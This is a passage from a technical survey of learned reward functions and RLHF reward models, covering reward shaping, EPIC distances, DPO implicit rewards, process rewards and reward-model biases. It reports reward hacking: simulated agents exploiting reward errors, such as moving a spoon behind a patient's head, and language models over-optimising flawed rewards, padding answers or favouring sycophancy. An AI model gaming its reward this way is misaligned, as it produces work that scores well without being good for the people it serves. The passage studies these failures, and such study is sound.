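| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned-return column shows that the training algorithm did not cause the failure, since it found behaviour with a higher learned return than that of the successful agents. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, training did fall short. Agents trained on the learned reward got a learned return of 191, compared with 816 for agents trained on the true reward.

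In the feeding task, the network learned to reward a small signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a small absolute distance. The two nearly always agree in the training data because the robot approaches from the front. When trained on the learned reward, the agent found that it could reduce the signed distance further by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed went with high reward slightly more often than not. The robot arm learned to spin much faster than in any training run, so a slight error in the reward produced a large gain in learned reward.

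More comparisons did not reliably help. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised the average true return in the feeding task from −153 to −27, but lowered it in the reaching task from −13 to −43. In the scratching task, success never rose above about 1%. This points to systematic error, but the evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests. Tien and colleagues formed the 52,326 pairs from only 324 runs, which may have covered few situations, and they averaged over just three seeds.

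Changing the inputs gave more direct evidence. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds, which have no effect on the true reward in the reaching task, the agents did much better. The scratching task improved sharply once the network received an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. If changing the inputs removes an error, the error comes at least partly from the inputs, and collecting more of the same data would be an inefficient way to fix it.

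EPIC distances confirmed that accuracy on training data can mislead. On the data used for reward learning, a larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one, with a distance of 0.210 compared with 0.233. On the states that agents visited during training, the larger network was farther from the true reward, at 0.707 compared with 0.598. A distance of 0.707 means that its reward was uncorrelated with the true reward there.

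Noisy labels had a similar but smaller effect. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues compared rewards learned from error-free labels with rewards learned from a labeller who sometimes chose the worse run. In other data sets from such a labeller, just under 3% of the labels were wrong. The rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the reward-learning data (a distance of 0.136, against 0.165 for error-free labels) but further from it on the agents' data (0.164 against 0.130).

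The distance between the two kinds of reward was 0.220 on the first data set and 0.209 on the second. The formula for shared error gives approximately zero for both distances, so the two kinds of reward seem to have had little measured error in common. This is surprising if both had learned the signed-distance rule, unless that rule contributes little to an average over many states. The distances are averages over three seeds, and the rewards differed in their labels as well as by chance, so we would need distances between rewards trained on the same kind of labels to tell how much of the error was random.

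### New agents on a finished reward

The AIRL rewards in PointMaze failed to train new agents, although the original agents had done well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for the same problem in rewards learned from comparisons. They froze each finished reward, trained new agents on it from scratch and measured the true return.

One of their tasks is a 20 by 20 grid with two rooms and a narrow gap between them, where the agent should stay in the inside room. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original agent, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original one. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so their performance would not have revealed this difference.

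McKinney and colleagues calculated the new agents' policies directly from the reward, so a failure of training is unlikely to explain the bad results. They trace those results to the outside room, where the original agents had seldom gone. Single networks gave some states there a higher reward than any state inside, and a new agent headed for them. Averaging the networks lowered these mistaken rewards, which suggests that much of the error was random. The gap in the data was systematic, because an agent that learns to stay inside will leave the same room unexplored in every run, but the values that the networks assigned to that room varied by chance.

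In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling. They learned ten rewards for each setting and trained five new agents on each reward. When the original agent trained longer between rounds, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse. With the longest training, almost all the labelled clips showed good running, and they suspect this made the reward a poor guide for an untrained agent. They found no such decline in a small gridworld, even though the EPIC distance from the true reward eventually grew there too.

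Training several new agents on each of several rewards can also separate bad luck in training from errors in the reward. Differences between agents trained on the same reward come from training. If average results vary between rewards by more than those differences explain, the rewards contain random error that affects the results. If agents fall short on every reward, the cause may be systematic error in the rewards or a training method that is too weak. Training agents on the true reward can help to check which it is.

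A more recent test had better results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) started from flawed hand-written rewards and used comparisons to learn a correction. New agents trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best possible return in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. Longer training improved the pandemic agents further, but in the glucose task the true return fell once training went well beyond the number of steps used during the repair.

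The glucose reward was frozen throughout, so its errors had been there from the start and the agents needed more training to exploit them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as were used during the repair. That avoids the decline without correcting the reward, and agents trained with a stronger algorithm might exploit the same errors in fewer steps.

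## Reward models for language models

Developers also train language models on rewards learned from people's or other language models' comparisons of responses to the same prompt, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most reward models give one score to a whole response, but some methods give a separate reward to every token (a word or piece of a word). Shaping can explain any division of a score among the tokens, but almost none of the noise in whole-response scores.

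### One score for the whole response

When a reward model scores whole responses, the task has a single step. The prompt x is the state, the response y is the action, and then the task ends. The terminal state has potential zero, so shaping adds the same constant, C(x) = −Φ(x), to the score of every response to x.

Comparisons cannot determine this constant, C(x). Reward models for text typically use the same comparison formula as DRLHP, with scores in place of summed rewards. Adding C(x) to both scores multiplies every exponential in the formula by exp(C(x)), and this factor cancels.

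The constant doesn't affect the best policy either. RLHF usually maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's responses have moved from those of a reference model, typically the same model before RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

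where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding C(x) multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/β), so the policy stays the same.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two responses, and β is 0.5. With scores of 1 and 0, the predicted preference for the first response is 73%, and the best policy writes it 88% of the time. Scores of 8 and 7 give the same two figures. Scores of 2 and 0 give 88% and 98%, so changing the scale matters here, although doubling β along with the scores would restore the original policy.

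No other change to the scores is harmless in this sense. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

If two reward models lead to the same policy with the same β and reference model, their scores differ only by a constant for each prompt. If the gap between their scores varies across responses to the same prompt, the difference is real unless a change of scale accounts for it.

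Subtracting the average score of the responses to each prompt therefore removes the shaping without a search for a potential. This avoids the doubt about Jenner and Gleave's mountain-car plots, where the noise may have remained because the search failed. With 16 responses per prompt, the subtraction removes only one sixteenth of the expected squared error if the errors are independent and equally large.

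Some real differences in reward are still harmless for particular uses. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and a program returns the one with the highest score. Changing the gaps between scores doesn't affect which response is returned, as long as their order stays the same.

### When prompt constants matter

Prompt constants do harm when someone compares scores across prompts. For example, a developer might keep only responses that score above 2 as training data. If the reward model has learned a constant of 3 for mathematics prompts and 0 for cooking prompts, the filter will keep poor mathematics responses and discard good recipes, even if the model ranks the responses to each prompt correctly.

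Prompt-specific constants can also distort ensembles that use the minimum or median score. Suppose three reward models add constants of 0, 10 and 20 to their scores for every response to a prompt, and otherwise disagree by only a point or two. The minimum always comes from the first model and the median from the second, so each rule copies one model. Averaging avoids this because the constants then shift every response's score equally.

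Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, address the free constant in reward scores by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. The penalty pulls each pair's average score towards zero, so different reward models end up with similar constants. It doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, since two excellent answers to one question and two terrible answers to another would both average about zero. Labels for individual responses, such as toxicity ratings, do determine the constant.

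### A reward for every token

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is all the text so far and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the next state. RLHF typically doesn't discount future rewards, so γ is 1.

These states form a tree because only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text, whereas an agent in a gridworld can reach the same square by many routes. Once two routes split, they don't meet again until the end of the task, so there are no diamonds and no curl to measure. Every complete response has potential zero at that end point, so only the total rewards of complete responses can be compared.

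Suppose two token rewards, R and R′, give every complete response to a prompt the same total, apart from a constant C that is the same for all responses to that prompt. They must then differ only by shaping. To prove it, let D = R′ − R, and take any unfinished text s:

1. Along any complete response that starts with s, the values of D add up to C.
2. Only one route leads to s, so the part of that sum before s is a fixed number.
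3. The part after s must then be the same however the response continues. Call it the remaining difference at s, and let Φ(s) be minus that number. At the end of a response nothing remains, so Φ is zero there.
4. If the next token turns s into s′, the remaining difference at s equals D for that token plus the remaining difference at s′. Rearranged, D = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping formula with γ = 1.

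Over any complete response to a prompt x, the shaping terms telescope to −Φ(x), which is the same for every response to that prompt. Shaping can therefore account for any division of credit among tokens, but not for errors in the relative total rewards of responses to the same prompt.

In a simple example, a language model answers the prompt "Is 51 a prime number?" with two tokens, "Yes" or "No" followed by a full stop or an exclamation mark. The true reward assigns the whole score to the last token, as RLHF usually does.

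| Response | True rewards | True total | Learned rewards | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No . | 0, 1 | 1 | 3, −1.5 | 1.5 |
| No ! | 0, 0.6 | 0.6 | 3, −1.9 | 1.1 |
| Yes . | 0, 0.2 | 0.2 | −2, 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Yes ! | 0, 0 | 0 | −2, 2.5 | 0.5 |

The learned reward differs from the true reward only by shaping, because every learned total is 0.5 above the true total. This holds even though the learned reward gives 2.7 to the full stop after the wrong answer, "Yes", and −1.5 to the full stop after the right one, "No". After "No", the learned reward minus the true reward is −1.5 − 1 = −2.5 for the full stop and −1.9 − 0.6 = −2.5 for the exclamation mark, so the potential there is 2.5. The potential is −2.5 after "Yes" and −0.5 at the prompt.

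Raising the reward for the exclamation mark after "Yes" from 2.5 to 3.7 brings the total for "Yes !" to 1.7, the highest of the four. After "Yes", the remaining difference is now 2.5 with one ending and 3.7 with the other, so no potential fits both, even though the faulty reward looks hardly any stranger than the harmless one.

A plot of token rewards along one response therefore cannot show an error, because some potential can make those rewards constant, as on the expert's route in mountain car. But across the whole tree of responses, shaping explains very little random noise. If responses have a fixed length and V tokens are possible at every step, there are V rewards for each potential value. When errors are independent, the least-squares split then removes only 1/V of the expected squared error, which is 0.002% with 50,000 possible tokens.

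### Implicit rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues substitute the logarithmic expression for r into the comparison formula, where the unknown Z(x) cancels. They then adjust the policy to make the recorded choices likely. The trained policy has an implicit reward, β log[π/π_ref], which one can also compute for each token.

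Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that for the optimal policy this token reward equals

r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where V* is the best achievable value from a given text, counting the KL penalty, and is zero at the end. The implicit reward is thus the true reward plus shaping with Φ = V*. It is the language-model counterpart of the advantage function that Knox and colleagues expect from human comparisons.

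In the two-token example, let β be 1 and let the reference model assign equal probability to both options at each step. The implicit reward is then 0.295 for "No" and −0.420 for "Yes". A full stop gets 0.180 after "No" and 0.095 after "Yes", while an exclamation mark gets −0.220 after "No" and −0.105 after "Yes". For each two-token response, the implicit rewards add up to 0.525 less than the true total.

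DPO has no arbitrary potential, unlike a network that can assign token rewards freely as long as they match the totals. The relative totals, β and the reference model determine the optimal policy and its token rewards. A low token reward means that responses containing that token tend to turn out worse than the alternatives. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a summary about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level post to a management one. The implicit rewards identified the false details and changed little elsewhere. They present this as qualitative evidence. It concerns how credit is divided among tokens, so checking whether the model has learned the right preferences still requires comparing totals.

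The overall level of the implicit reward can also mislead, because a fall is not in itself a sign of error. At the start of DPO the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero. Once the policy changes, the average reward over the reference model's own responses is negative, because it equals −β times a KL divergence. In the example this average falls to −0.075, although training has succeeded perfectly. In real runs that began with ordinary fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell while the gap between them grew.

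### Rewards for reasoning steps

Process reward models score the individual steps of a solution, such as the lines of a calculation. These scores count as shaping if they shift the total reward of every solution to a given problem by the same amount. Suppose each step earns the change in the estimated chance of reaching a correct answer, and the last step replaces the estimate with the actual result. The intermediate estimates then cancel, and the total is the result minus the starting estimate, which is the same for every solution to that problem. If each correct step instead earns 1 point, a correct five-step solution gets 5 points and an equally good three-step solution gets 3, so training encourages the language model to pad its answers. A designer may also want process rewards to change the totals, for instance to mark down a right answer that rests on faulty reasoning, in which case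 the true reward depends on more than the final result.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) overlooks the condition on the potential at the end of a response. The method adds a learned term, built from token-level potentials, to the score. Chu claims that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged because the term's sum depends only on the initial and final states. But the final state is the response itself, which the policy chooses. With γ = 1, the term sums to φ(x, y) − φ(x), where φ is the potential, and this changes the relative totals of responses unless φ is equal for all complete responses.

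Chu reports a win rate of 90.8% on a test of instruction following, against 84.3% for the same training algorithm, GRPO, without the added term. GRPO measures each response against others to the same prompt, so a term that was the same for every response to a prompt would have cancelled out. The improvement, if it is real, must come from changes in how the responses' total rewards compare. This is plausible because Chu trains the added term to separate preferred from rejected responses, which makes it a second reward model.

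### Do retrained reward models agree?

Shaping explains very little of the noise in whole-response scores, so the repeated-training tests described earlier are needed to study the rest. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models from Gemma-2B with the same data and settings. The models gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. This example doesn't show how far the models disagree about which response is better, because the spread could come entirely from a constant that each model adds to every score for a given prompt.

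Eisenstein and colleagues ran a test that is unaffected by adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Some of those differences may have been near-ties. But reward models from other pretraining runs gave a model's top-scoring responses significantly lower scores than that model did, as one would expect if each model overrates the responses it scores highest.

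Combining five reward models helped, especially when they had different pretraining seeds, but it did not remove errors that all five shared. Summaries still became too long when the language model was trained for summary quality and too short when it was trained for factual accuracy.

Banerjee and colleagues penalise the language model more for moving away from the reference model on responses where the ten reward models disagree. They trained 80 small language models (GPT-2) with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary one, then scored them all with a larger reward model that stood in for the true reward. With the ordinary penalty, 29% ended up worse than the reference model, compared with 5% under the new one. The average scores, 0.31 and 0.34, were not significantly different, so the benefit was a smaller spread in scores. If the measure of disagreement uses raw scores, it also counts harmless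 differences in prompt constants. Subtracting each reward model's average score for the prompt first would avoid that.

### Biases that recur across models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for systematic errors in five public reward models, including the top model in a standard ranking. To test for length bias, they paired a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct answer of about 170 words, and then with a wordier version of the correct answer, about 480 words long. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer equally often in both cases. All five showed a significant length effect, but in different directions. The oldest favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, gave correct answers lower scores for being long.

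Other biases had the same direction in all five models. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also selected questions that each model got right and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then favoured that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Three of the five share a training pipeline, so their errors are not independent, but an error that appears in all five is unlikely to come from an unlucky random seed.

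The labels are one likely source of bias in reward models. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference data sets. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives a clearer example. A language model, Gemma, compared responses under written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, yet a reward model fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The paper also fits a version whose weights must have the intended sign, but someone must first identify the unwanted behaviour.

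Prompt constants can also distort measurements of bias. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models that penalised long answers in the mathematics test, still had a correlation of 0.27 between score and length across a broad set of prompts. Longer answers may have been better there, or prompts that call for long answers may have higher constants. Comparing responses to the same prompt rules out the second explanation. Fein and colleagues did this with 64 responses to each of 512 prompts and found an average correlation of 0.10 in absolute value. They reduced it to 0.04 by removing the direction in the network's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones. The technique failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without harmful side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

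### Training on an imperfect score

Whether such errors matter depends on how far training moves the language model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus like the entropy-regularised expert's. Prompt constants still cancel, but the best policy no longer contains the factor π_ref, so training no longer discourages strange text that scores well.

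Çağatan and Akgün trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used another language model to judge the summaries. At 2.8 billion parameters, every version with the randomness bonus over-optimised the learned reward and failed to beat the model before RLHF. Training with the KL penalty stayed stable and effective, even at a learning rate at least ten times higher. The other two sizes trained stably with the bonus at a low learning rate. Each setting was run only once, so the odd pattern across sizes may be chance. Still, a reward model that seems adequate under a KL penalty may contain errors that the penalty keeps the language model from exploiting.

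Poor results after training are not proof of wrong preferences, however. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that even a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can train a language model very slowly. Consider a policy with one adjustable number, or logit, for each response. Raising the logit of response y changes the average reward at the rate

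π(y|x) × (r(x, y) − average reward).

If three equally likely responses score 1, 0 and −1, the rates are 0.33, 0 and −0.33. If they score 0.01, 0 and −0.01, the order is the same but the rates are a hundred times smaller. Rescaling the scores would fix this example, but it doesn't help if the large gaps in score are between responses that the language model almost never writes.

Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the language model currently gives to a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that, as this variance shrinks, the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the variance. A reward model that suits one language model may still train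 another slowly, because the other model gives different responses.

In their main experiment, a strong existing reward model served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between true rewards without changing their order. After putting the rewards on a common scale, they used each model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. The sixth had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, and training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. The learned model with the highest variance, 0.63, ranked only 66% of the language model's own response pairs correctly.

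Across the six reward models, the correlation with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the language model's own responses. Six is a small sample, and the deliberately flattened model lowers the correlation for accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation than either, at 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on one learned reward increased the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, the gain in true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward than under the true reward, and it could reverse as the language model began to exploit errors in the learned reward.
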